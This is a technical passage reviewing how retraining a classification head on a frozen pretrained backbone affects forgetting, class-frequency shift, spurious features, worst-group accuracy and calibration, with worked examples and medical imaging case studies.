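A well-known earlier result favoured head-only training for a different reason. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) gave pretrained backbones new heads and tested the adapted models on images unlike those used to adapt them. In one case, models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects.

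| Average accuracy (%) | New images like the training images | Images from a different source |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Head-only training beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The gap was largest for the models trained on sketches, which scored 79.7% with head-only training and 55.5% with full fine-tuning. This is not forgetting in the sense used so far, because the heads were new and nobody tested an old task. But cases missing from a hospital's local data are similar to the shifted images in that the adapted model has to handle them without having trained on anything like them.

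Kumar and colleagues explain the gap with a linear model that can be reduced to two inputs. Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The backbone computes one feature, x₁ + x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. Head-only training gives v = 2, which is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 also changes the backbone. With very small steps, it ends with a backbone weight of about 1.60 on x₁ and v of about 1.25. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly. However, the backbone's weight on x₂ is still 1, because no training example could change it, so the model predicts about 2x₁ + 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₁ + 2x₂.

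Training the head first avoids this, because once v is 2, the error is zero and full fine-tuning changes nothing. In one experiment with real images, training the head and then fine-tuning the whole model changed the features about a twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

The advantage of head-only training depends on good features and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained backbone, full fine-tuning scored 71% on one of the shifted test sets, compared with 66% for head-only training. Full fine-tuning also scored higher, 92.3% to 82.7%, on images collected in almost the same way as the training images.

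*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) later found the opposite order on shifted images. Of the seven ways of adapting a model that it compared, head-only training was the worst at 61% and full fine-tuning the best at 73%. Weaker features or smaller shifts might explain the reversal, but the averages don't show whether they do.

A new head's performance also depends on which layer feeds it. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) attached linear heads at different depths of pretrained vision transformers. When the new data differed a lot from the pretraining data, heads on intermediate layers did better than heads on the last ones. In that case, a developer could get better results from a frozen backbone by attaching the head to an earlier layer, but the old W can't serve as a starting point there because it was trained on the final layer's features.

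### Features that never develop

A network that sees its training data in separate parts may miss useful features even if it forgets nothing. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, point out that some features help with two sets of data but aren't necessary for either one alone. Networks tend to learn the simplest features that fit the data they are training on, so a network that trains on the sets one after the other may never learn the shared features.

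To test this, they divided CIFAR-100 at random into four equal parts and trained a ResNet-18 on one part after another. They judged the features by training a fresh head on all the data:

| How the backbone trained | Accuracy of a fresh head (%) |
|---|---|
| On one part after another | 64.64 |
| Same, with the features of all four saved backbones combined | 70.39 |
| On all data so far at each stage | 74.29 |
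| On everything at once from the start | 75.18 |

Forgetting can't affect the combined features, because they include the output of every saved version. They still scored 3.9 points lower than the features of a network that could also train on the earlier data. Hess and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of "co-observation", meaning training on earlier and later data together. A gap of 2 to 3 points also appeared on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, including with two methods that learn features without labels.

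Overfitting may explain part of the gap on CIFAR-100. Each saved backbone had just made 100 passes over one quarter of the images, whereas the final stage, which used all the data, made only about 25. The experiment also measured overall accuracy on random parts of one dataset, not whether the network could tell apart two particular classes it had seen separately. Hess and colleagues, though, cite earlier studies in which confusion between such classes persisted after researchers had dealt with forgetting.

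Replaying stored images can restore some of the benefit. On the ImageNet subset, storing about 15% of the images from each earlier part matched the combined features. Storing 30% closed about a third of the remaining gap to training on all data so far.

Hess and colleagues note that a frozen backbone avoids the effect because its features no longer develop. But a frozen backbone also can't learn features it lacks. If the vendor's backbone never trained on free air and bowel loops together, it may represent them almost identically. Keeping every old scan would then not help unless someone also retrained the backbone.

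### Large language models

Recent work on large language models mostly compares full fine-tuning with LoRA. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about invented authors. They then measured how the models' scores changed on four tests of general ability: two of common sense, one of general knowledge and one of following instructions.

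| Model and training | Questions on new facts (% correct) | Average change on four general tests (points) | Change in following instructions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 53.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | +3.1 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | −9.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, adaptive learning rate | 83.3 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
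| Llama-3-8B, before training | 52.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.3 | −9.0 | −21.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, low learning rate | 69.5 | −1.4 | −6.2 |
| LoRA | 82.0 | −5.3 | −15.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, adaptive learning rate | 84.3 | −1.2 | 0.0 |

LoRA learned almost as much as full fine-tuning here but protected old abilities only modestly. With LoRA, Llama-3-8B lost 15.7 points on following instructions and less than 4 on each of the other tests, so its average hides a large regression.

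The adaptive method, called FINCH, lowers the learning rate when the loss on the current batch is high. Prashant and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the increase in the old tasks' loss at each step is at most roughly proportional to

η √L

where η is the learning rate and L is the loss on the current batch. FINCH sets η in proportion to 1/√L, up to a maximum, so that this limit stays about the same throughout training. Most of the reduction in learning rate comes early, when the new facts are still unfamiliar and the loss is high.

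The learning rate also helps explain why studies disagree about LoRA. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced that pattern with GPT-2 when each method used the learning rate that was best for the new task. But when the learning rate could vary, there was always a fully fine-tuned version that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting.

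Other results are more favourable to LoRA. In *GeRe* (2025), a language model learned 15 tasks in a row, and LoRA preserved the model's general abilities much better than full fine-tuning while changing only 0.042% of the weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier work in which LoRA often, but not always, forgot less. The evidence suggests that LoRA is a reasonable default when there is little time to tune the learning rate, but that it does not reliably prevent forgetting.

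Another weakness of this research is how it measures forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) points out that most earlier studies tested only a small fraction of the abilities that matter when people use language models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) measures forgetting question by question, because gaining one fact doesn't make up for losing another. It also corrects for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

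Little of this applies directly to a frozen language model with a new classification head. The original output layer works as before, so the losses in the table can't occur. The new head can forget what it learned only if someone retrains it.

Once someone does retrain it, the link between learning rate and forgetting applies in a simpler form. For a linear softmax head without a bias, one step of plain gradient descent on a single local case changes any logit of an old case by at most

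η × |feature overlap| × √(L/2)

This follows from the earlier formula for the change in an old logit, because no entry of the loss gradient can be larger than √(L/2). In the earlier example with classes A, B and C, where the loss was 0.69, the limit was 0.65 and the largest change was 0.55. A lower learning rate on high-loss batches would limit the damage from each step, but many small steps in the same direction can still flip a prediction, which is the main danger for absent classes.

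## How local data change which cases fail

The new head's final weights depend mainly on the local data, though a lower learning rate makes each training step smaller. Even when the local data include every class and training goes well, the new head can fail on different cases from the old one, although both receive the same feature vectors. Its scores reflect how common each class is at the site. It gives more weight to features that happen to predict the local labels, and it has only a handful of examples to fit for a rare group.

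### Class frequency

For a disease that is either present or absent, Bayes' rule splits the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) into two parts:

log-odds given x = log [p(x | disease) / p(x | no disease)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the share of patients who have the disease. The first part measures how strongly the scan points to disease. The second depends only on how common the disease is. A head trained with cross-entropy on enough data approximates the whole sum, so the class frequencies of its training data end up in every score. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses the term "implicit prior" for these built-in frequencies.

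Suppose the disease affected 10% of the vendor's patients but only 1% of the hospital's. The prior log-odds of disease fall from log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2 to log(0.01/0.99) = −4.6. If sick patients' scans look the same at both places, as do healthy patients' scans, the log-odds for every scan fall by about 2.4. A scan that the old head scored 0.70 had log-odds of 0.85. With the new head, its log-odds are −1.55, a probability of about 0.18.

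A score of 0.18 is correct for the average local patient with the scan pattern that used to score 0.70, but not for every such patient. Suppose the hospital sees 10,000 patients, and 500 of them come from a high-risk clinic where 10% have the disease. Then 50 of the clinic's patients are sick, as are 50 of the other 9,500. The pattern appears in 42% of sick patients and 2% of healthy ones, and the features can't be used to tell which patients came from the clinic.

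| | Patients with the pattern | Sick | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk clinic | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 210 | 21 | 10% |
| All patients | 240 | 42 | 17.5% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the old head flags all 240 patients and is wrong about 198 of them. The new head flags none and is wrong about 42, so accuracy over the 10,000 patients rises by about 1.6 points. But the new head misses 21 sick patients from the clinic, where the old score of 0.70 was exactly right and the old head caught them. If the hospital records where patients come from, it can use the old score for the clinic and the new one for everyone else, which leaves 30 errors among the 240.

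If only the class frequencies have changed, then instead of retraining W, the hospital can add log(q/π) to each class's logit, where q is the class's local share and π is its share in the old training data. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues tested a closely related correction on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task and resampled the test images to make the largest class up to ten times as common as the smallest. The networks' probabilities became less well calibrated as the class frequencies moved further from those in the development data.

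Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all logits by one number, did not solve the problem, because dividing log-odds of 0.85 by any positive number leaves them positive. The probability therefore stays above 0.5 when it should be 0.18. Godau and colleagues added a constant for each class and fitted it with examples weighted by the expected local frequencies. This kept the calibration error close to zero and cut the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25% compared with no correction. Their method needs an estimate of the local frequencies but no labelled local scans.

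If the hospital has no such estimate, it can use expectation-maximization to infer the local frequencies from the model's predictions on unlabelled cases. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* points out that the method only rescales probabilities, so a class with a probability of zero stays at zero.

These corrections assume that scans of sick patients and scans of healthy patients each look the same as before. A new scanner breaks that assumption. A different mix of patients may also break it, if the sick ones now come at an earlier stage of the disease. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, lists the selection of patients and the season among the common causes of changed frequencies. Either may also change how the images of sick or healthy patients look.

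### Averages and worst-group accuracy

As with the free air scans, gains on common cases can outweigh losses on rare ones. Suppose a test set has 900 common cases and 100 rare ones. After retraining, accuracy rises from 90% to 93% on the common cases (810 to 837 correct) and falls from 80% to 60% on the rare ones (80 to 60 correct). The total correct goes from 890 to 897, so the reported accuracy rises from 89.0% to 89.7%.

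Whether the total rises depends on the mix of cases. If rare cases make up a share r of the test set, overall accuracy changes by

3(1 − r) − 20r

percentage points. This is positive as long as r is below 3/23, or about 13%. At a site where 20% of cases are rare, the same new head would lower overall accuracy by 1.6 points.

Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which in the example falls from 80% to 60%. Computing it requires someone to define the groups and label the test cases by group. It reflects only the worst group, so if that group stays at 60%, another can fall from 95% to 70% without changing the result. When the worst group is small, chance alone can move the figure by several points.

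### How a spurious feature gains weight

The standard example of a dataset with a spurious feature is Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, so the background predicts the label well.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network's logits on Waterbirds images are close to a sum of one part for the bird and one for the background, which makes it possible to estimate the background's contribution. On land backgrounds, the training set has 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds, so the log-odds of "waterbird" given the background alone are −4.1. On water backgrounds, it has 1,057 waterbirds and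 184 landbirds, and the log-odds are +1.7.

If a waterbird on land has an appearance 20 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird, the bird contributes log 20, or +3.0, to the log-odds of the right answer. A head that fits the training data adds −4.1 for the land background, which leaves the right answer a probability of only 24%. A head trained on equal numbers from all four groups would add nothing for the background and would give the right answer a probability of 95% from the same feature vector.

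### Repairing a head with balanced data

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this into a repair method called deep feature reweighting. They took networks pretrained on general data and trained all the layers on the task without balancing the groups. They then froze the backbone and replaced the head with a new linear one, trained on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. They kept every case from the smallest group and randomly sampled the same number from each of the others, which on Waterbirds means 133 images per group. They repeated the fit with ten different samples and averaged the weights.

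Besides Waterbirds, they used three benchmarks. CelebA is the blond hair task that Deng and colleagues used, in which blond men make up about 1% of the photographs. In MultiNLI, the model classifies how one sentence relates to another, and words such as "no" and "never" tend to appear when the two sentences contradict each other. CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions a religion, race, gender or similar attribute.

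| Accuracy (%) | Worst group, old head | Worst group, balanced head | Mean, old head | Mean, balanced head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Accuracy on the worst group rose on all four benchmarks, and by 41 points on CelebA. The results were close to those of a leading method that trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training example. But mean accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell on all four, so a developer choosing between the two heads by that measure would have kept the old one.

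The repair works because the backbone had learned to represent the birds as well as the backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network whose training data contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images but about 94% on birds against plain grey. However, when they stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck and made the digit match the label perfectly in training, even a head trained on balanced data could not separate cars from trucks well.

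Networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture more than shape. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues froze the backbone of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and retrained the head on a version of ImageNet with the original textures replaced by artistic styles. On images whose shape and texture suggested different classes, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Adding the ordinary photographs to the retraining data avoided most of that loss, with accuracy at 74.5% and the shape share at 30.6%.

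In CelebA experiments by Deng and colleagues, worst-group accuracy depended heavily on the data used to retrain the head. New heads trained on the original, unbalanced photographs reached only 36.5% to 45.4%, about 40 points below heads trained on balanced data, although different optimizers may account for part of the gap. The backbones came from six training methods, five of them designed to reduce reliance on spurious features.

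Unfreezing the backbone does not help here. When Deng and colleagues continued ordinary training of all layers on the unbalanced photographs, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 43.7% for a model with a balanced head and from 86.3% to 42.6% for the best of the six models.

### Testing whether group balance is the cause

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the head can help the worst group even when the retraining data are as unbalanced as the original training data. That would mean something other than balance can cause the improvement. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated this result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* and concluded that the improvement was largely due to better balance in the retraining data after all.

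The first hypothesis was neural collapse. Late in training, each class's feature vectors can shrink towards their average. The largest groups dominate that average, so the head would learn a boundary that suits those groups. The features of held-out data do not collapse this way, so a head retrained on them might find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which in some settings is also best for the worst-performing group.

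Hill and colleagues rejected the hypothesis after testing each step on the same four benchmarks. They measured the ratio of the spread of feature vectors within a class to the distance between classes. Neural collapse would drive this ratio to zero, but it did not approach zero on any benchmark, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained heads were also still some distance from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

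They then varied group balance directly. Within each class, they removed data until the smaller group was 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 times the size of the larger one. They did this separately for the data used to train the whole network and the data used to retrain the head, keeping the total amount in each stage constant and the classes equal in size. For comparison, they trained whole networks on the data from both stages together.

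Retraining the head clearly raised worst-group accuracy only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data, and lowered it when they were worse balanced. A retrained head scored about as well on the worst group as a whole network trained at the same ratio. The correlation between the two scores averaged 0.997 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. These coefficients are rough because they come from only five ratios with three runs of each, and one of the five averaged for CelebA was 0.35. Tests with a small vision transformer on the two image datasets showed the same pattern.

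Mean accuracy, by contrast, changed very little across the ratios. A hospital that checked only the mean could hardly have told whether accuracy on its worst group was rising or falling.

MultiNLI was the exception, as worst-group accuracy fell when the retraining data approached equal group sizes. Hill and colleagues attribute this to a property of the dataset, citing later work in which the best mix for MultiNLI contains more of the large groups than of the small ones. Equal group sizes are therefore a good default but not always the best choice. Kirichenko and colleagues gained almost nine points on MultiNLI with equal groups, so how the head is fitted probably matters too. For instance, they penalized large weights, which Hill and colleagues did not do.

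The way LaBonte and colleagues set up their experiments explains the earlier puzzle. On Waterbirds, they took their retraining data from the validation set, where half of the waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% in the training set. The data were therefore much better balanced than they seemed. On CelebA and CivilComments, they repeated examples of the smaller class while training the whole network, which weakens the network and leaves more errors for retraining the head to correct. Hill and colleagues found that, without any balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within the normal variation between runs.

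### Too few examples of a rare group

Local data are often both unbalanced and scarce. Hill and colleagues could make the groups equal by discarding data, but a hospital with ten scans of free air would have only 20 scans left if it did the same.

With so few examples, coincidences look like signals. Suppose each of 512 features is on or off at random with equal probability. The chance that a given feature is on in all of five scans is 1/32, so about 16 features will be on in all five by luck alone. With ten scans, the expected number falls to one half. Real features are neither random nor independent, but the head can still give weight to whatever the few scans happen to share, such as having been taken on a portable machine. For this reason, Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

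The developer can also keep all the data and give each rare case more weight in the loss. The usual weight is the ratio of class sizes, or 99 for 990 common scans and ten rare ones. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too little when examples are few compared with the number of features. They analyse a linear head with two classes, squared loss and feature vectors that spread equally in every direction around each class's average. In that setting, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate simplifies to

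weight = (n_common − d/2) / (n_rare − d/2)

where n_common and n_rare are the numbers of cases and d is the number of features. With plenty of data, d/2 hardly matters and the weight is the usual ratio. With 990 and ten scans and d = 12, it is 984/4 = 246, about two and a half times the usual ratio. From d = 20 upwards, no weight can equalize the error rates, and the rare class keeps the higher one.

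If d is set to 512, the number of features in the backbone, the formula requires more than 256 rare scans. In practice, d can be much smaller because most features carry little separate information. Stromberg and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of a ResNet-34 on each task before retraining its head. They found that two or three directions held 99% of the variation in the feature vectors, and used that number for d. In their tests with as few as 20 retraining images, the larger weight gave much better accuracy on the worse class than the usual ratio. A downloaded backbone not fine-tuned for the task may well spread its information over more directions, and so need more rare cases.

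In the same analysis, weighting beats discarding common cases because it uses all the data, but the advantage disappears as the dataset grows. Hill and colleagues found the opposite on CelebA, where heads retrained on groups cut to equal size consistently did better than heads trained with weights or repeated examples. They trained with cross-entropy and balanced the groups instead of the classes, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer can't rely on the theory alone and should compare both methods on held-out cases from the rare group.

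### When nobody has labelled the groups

All of this assumes that someone knows the groups. A hospital usually has a diagnosis for each scan, but it may not have recorded the features that cause errors, or may not know what they are.

Balancing the classes needs no group labels and sometimes helps underrepresented groups too. In CelebA, blond men make up 6% of blond people but only about 1% of the photographs, so making the classes equal also gives blond men more weight. Hill and colleagues found that a network whose head was retrained on balanced classes could match the best class-balanced network, even when the network was worse before retraining. MultiNLI already has equal classes, so balancing them changes nothing.

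Automatic feature reweighting uses the model's own mistakes to find cases that need more weight. The weight of a held-out case is proportional to

exp(−γ p)

divided by the size of its class, where p is the probability that the original model gives to the correct label and γ is a number the developer chooses. With γ = 4, a case with p = 0.2 counts e³, or about 20, times as much as a case of the same class with p = 0.95. Since spurious features mislead the model mostly on rare groups, this brings the data closer to group balance without naming any group. It also gives more weight to mislabelled cases, which look exactly like mistakes.

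In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the rare cases while the backbone is still training. They measure how much more similar each example is to its own class's average than to the other class's average, then split the examples in half by this difference. The half with the smaller differences should contain more cases in which the spurious feature points to the wrong class. They train the backbone to do well on both halves. At the end, they freeze several saved versions of the backbone, fit a balanced head to each and keep the version that does best with its new head. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across their benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same labels.

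A hospital comparing vendors can also use their way of choosing a backbone. It should compare the backbones with retrained heads, because one that does badly on the worst group with its original head may be the best after retraining. The method still needs group labels on the validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this field use such labels, at least for choosing settings, and argue that anyone who has them should train on them as well.

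*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) instead lets the new head differ from the old one only along a few directions. Its method, MARLA, selects these directions using the original model's probabilities for the correct labels, and needs no group labels. The paper's more basic objection to methods that rely on group labels is that they assume someone already knows which groups matter.

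If the hospital suspects a problem, labelling a small sample is often the better use of its time. The balanced set for Waterbirds had only 532 images. Finding enough cases of the rare group is the hard part, because if the group makes up 1% of scans, the hospital has to go through about 10,000 random scans to collect 100 cases.

### Calibration after retraining

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the scans with a score of 0.70 really show the disease. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

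ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total.

Like accuracy, calibration can be good on average but poor within groups. In the example with the high-risk clinic, the new head gives 240 patients a score of 0.175, and 17.5% of them are sick. The score is perfectly calibrated for the 240 patients as a whole, but it is far too low for the clinic's patients and too high for the others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could be calibrated even if it gave every case the same score, as long as that score equaled the overall frequency of the outcome.

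Balancing the training data helps rare groups but makes the predicted probabilities wrong. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports that logistic regression trained on balanced classes strongly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome and ranked patients no better than a model trained on the uncorrected data. A linear head on frozen features is a logistic regression, so the result applies to it directly. If 1% of patients have a disease and the developer trains on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the predicted log-odds rise by log 99, or about 4.6. A patient whose true risk is 1% then gets a score of 50%, and one whose true risk is 10% gets 92%.

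Subtracting 4.6 from the log-odds corrects this. It changes only a constant, so a spurious feature that lost its weight through group balancing does not regain it. But the scores of most sick patients may then fall below 0.5 again, and the hospital needs a lower threshold. With calibrated scores, the threshold that minimizes the expected cost is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

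If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and the patients with a score of 0.175 are flagged after all. Godau and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to data with other class frequencies, so the hospital should set the threshold after correcting the scores.

The kind of head also matters when examples are few. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) fine-tuned whole networks and then replaced their linear heads with TabPFN, a pretrained model for classifying rows of numbers. This lowered the expected calibration error from between 0.13 and 0.23 to 0.07 with few examples and 0.02 with many.

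Good calibration on local data may not last when the images change. Lehmann and colleagues trained linear heads on 16 frozen backbones to classify satellite images. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and the calibration error was typically between 0.03 and 0.04. They then added artificial cloud to the test images. At the middle of five cloud levels, accuracy fell to 34%, and the calibration error was above 0.2 for all but one backbone. Almost all the models became overconfident. Neither temperature scaling fitted on clean images nor averaging five heads fixed this. A head based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

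Overconfidence also weakens the common safeguard of sending only the least certain cases to a person. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was 15%, but the models' confidence scores were still so high that this rule would have sent almost none of their errors to a person.

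## Local retraining in hospitals

A clinical study can show whether a retrained head forgets only if it freezes the backbone, retrains an existing head at a second site, and then tests it again at the first. Very few studies do all three. Most published work on adapting a model to one hospital trains every layer or doesn't retest the model at the original site.

### Heads on frozen backbones

The closest match is *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* (2025), in which Kumari, Bozorgpour and colleagues classified white blood cells into three types using images from four centres, two with blood smears and two with bone marrow. They froze a pretrained backbone and trained a head of five fully connected layers on one centre after another, each time starting from the previous centre's head. They repeated this with the centres in four different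 orders and kept testing the model on earlier centres.

The table shows averages over the four orders. Forgetting is how far accuracy on a centre falls below its level just after training on that centre, averaged over all later tests. ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, and the other three backbones were pretrained on pathology images.

| Frozen backbone | Forgetting, new data only (points) | Final accuracy, new data only (%) | Forgetting with replay (points) | Final accuracy with replay (%) | All centres together (%) |
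|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.1 | 60.2 | 6.6 | 77.9 | 87.9 |
| RetCCL | 28.4 | 67.8 | 4.7 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
| CTransPath | 29.0 | 68.6 | 2.6 | 89.6 | 92.1 |
| UNI | 17.1 | 80.3 | 2.9 | 90.5 | 92.8 |

Even with UNI, the strongest backbone, a head trained only on the newest centre lost 17 points on earlier ones. Every centre had all three cell types, so missing classes can't be the cause, but different class frequencies may be part of it. Eosinophils made up 55% of the training images at one centre and 6% at another, while the test images were split evenly among the cell types.

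The replay method stores ten summary feature vectors per centre instead of images. During later training, it generates similar vectors, labels them with the old head's predictions and mixes them with the new data. It also uses knowledge distillation from the old head.

These losses are probably larger than they would be between two similar hospitals, because blood and bone marrow samples differ in more than the scanner. Each centre's test set also had only 50 images per cell type.

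Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The data covered 143,049 patients at five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto. The model was an LSTM, a network that processes a series of measurements in order. The researchers pretrained it on data from several hospitals, then froze everything except the final layer and fine-tuned that layer for one or ten passes over the new data.

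When Subasri and colleagues matched fine-tuning to the type of hospital, results improved at every site but one. But as they fine-tuned on more data from community hospitals, results at the academic hospitals got steadily worse. They don't give the size of the decline or identify the pretrained model they started from in the main article. If that model had already been trained on data from academic hospitals, the decline is an example of forgetting in a head.

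The network has a single output, so no other class could score higher than the correct one. The study's main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Changing the constant b shifts all logits by the same amount without changing their order, so it cannot affect AUROC. If the decline was in AUROC, the new weights must have worsened the ranking of academic patients.

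Before fine-tuning, models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but the reverse was not true. Moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. Subasri and colleagues suggest that community hospitals' higher share of admissions from nursing homes may contribute to this drop. Training on data from all seven hospitals together raised average AUROC by 0.04 at both types of hospital.

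Mixing old and new data appears to cause much less forgetting. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on six frozen pathology backbones to distinguish 14 kinds of soft tissue tumour. The classifiers for four of the backbones learned how much weight to give each part of a slide, and those for the other two were logistic regressions. The team first trained them all on 835 slides stained at one London hospital. Accuracy was clearly lower on slides stained mostly at other hospitals. With UNI-v2, for example, average accuracy across the 14 tumour types was 94% on the London hospital's slides and 84% on the others.

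Chai and colleagues then added 121 slides from the mixed collection to the training data. Accuracy on 813 other slides from that collection rose significantly for three of the six backbones: Path Foundation, UNI-v2 and CONCH-v1.5. Accuracy for the same three fell slightly on the home hospital's own 280 test slides, and a hospital that tested only on the mixed collection would have missed this. One percentage point on the home test set is only about three slides, and the article reports no significance test for the decline.

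Other head-only medical studies fit a new head for a new task, so there is no old behaviour to lose. For diabetic eye disease, *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2026) found that a linear head on the frozen retinal model RETFound did substantially better than fine-tuning on a small dataset. In *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2025), the linear head on the paper's own retinal model has 385 parameters, compared with about 303 million in a fully fine-tuned RETFound.

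Freezing the backbone can also leave the head with too little information to predict well. *Foundation model-powered deep learning of endometrial histology* (2026) tried to predict from womb-lining tissue whether fertility treatment would lead to a birth. A fully trained ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.84 on internal test data but only 0.44 on an external set (guessing would give 0.5). A linear head on a frozen backbone did better on the external set than on the internal one, but its internal AUROC was 0.63, not significantly better than chance.

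### A colorectal classifier at two hospitals

The most detailed recent account of errors moving between classes comes from a study of full fine-tuning. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) compared models from two Japanese hospitals, in Sendai and Hirosaki. The models classify small square patches of colonoscopy images as background, low-grade dysplasia (mildly abnormal tissue), high-grade dysplasia, superficially invasive cancer or deeply invasive cancer.

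Three ResNet-50 models trained at Sendai had an average accuracy of 71.1% on 142,878 patches from Hirosaki. New ResNet-50 models trained at Hirosaki reached 77.0%, with every lesion classified by a model that had not trained on it. Recall, the share of a class's patches that the model labels correctly, did not rise for every class:

| Class | Lesions at Hirosaki | Patches | Recall, Sendai models (%) | Recall, Hirosaki models (%) | Change in correct patches |
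|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | – | 92,814 | 89.6 | 95.7 | +5,645 |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 257 | 16,497 | 20.4 | 65.4 | +7,432 |
| High-grade dysplasia | 126 | 19,126 | 67.5 | 41.7 | −4,928 |
| Superficially invasive cancer | 11 | 8,207 | 3.6 | 17.5 | +1,139 |
| Deeply invasive cancer | 8 | 6,234 | 30.1 | 16.0 | −874 |

The losses on high-grade dysplasia and deeply invasive cancer are not forgetting, because Hirosaki trained all layers of its models starting from ImageNet weights, without using Sendai's images, and nobody tested the models at Sendai. But the losses would be regressions if Hirosaki had been using the Sendai models and replaced them with its own. The summary measures would hide these regressions, since all four improved. Balanced accuracy, which averages the five recalls and so gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, rose from 42.2% to 47.3%.

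Much of the change was in how the models separated low-grade from high-grade dysplasia. The Sendai models labelled 62% of low-grade patches as high-grade, while the Hirosaki models did so for only 23%, but the share of high-grade patches labelled as low-grade rose from 9% to 35%. The share of deeply invasive cancer patches labelled as low-grade dysplasia or background also rose, from 18% to 31%. This mistake is more dangerous than confusing deeply invasive cancer with another cancer.

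Some of the lower recall for deeply invasive cancer may come from a stricter threshold. The Hirosaki models gave that label to 3,551 patches, compared with 7,621 for the Sendai models, and were right slightly more often when they did (28% against 25%).

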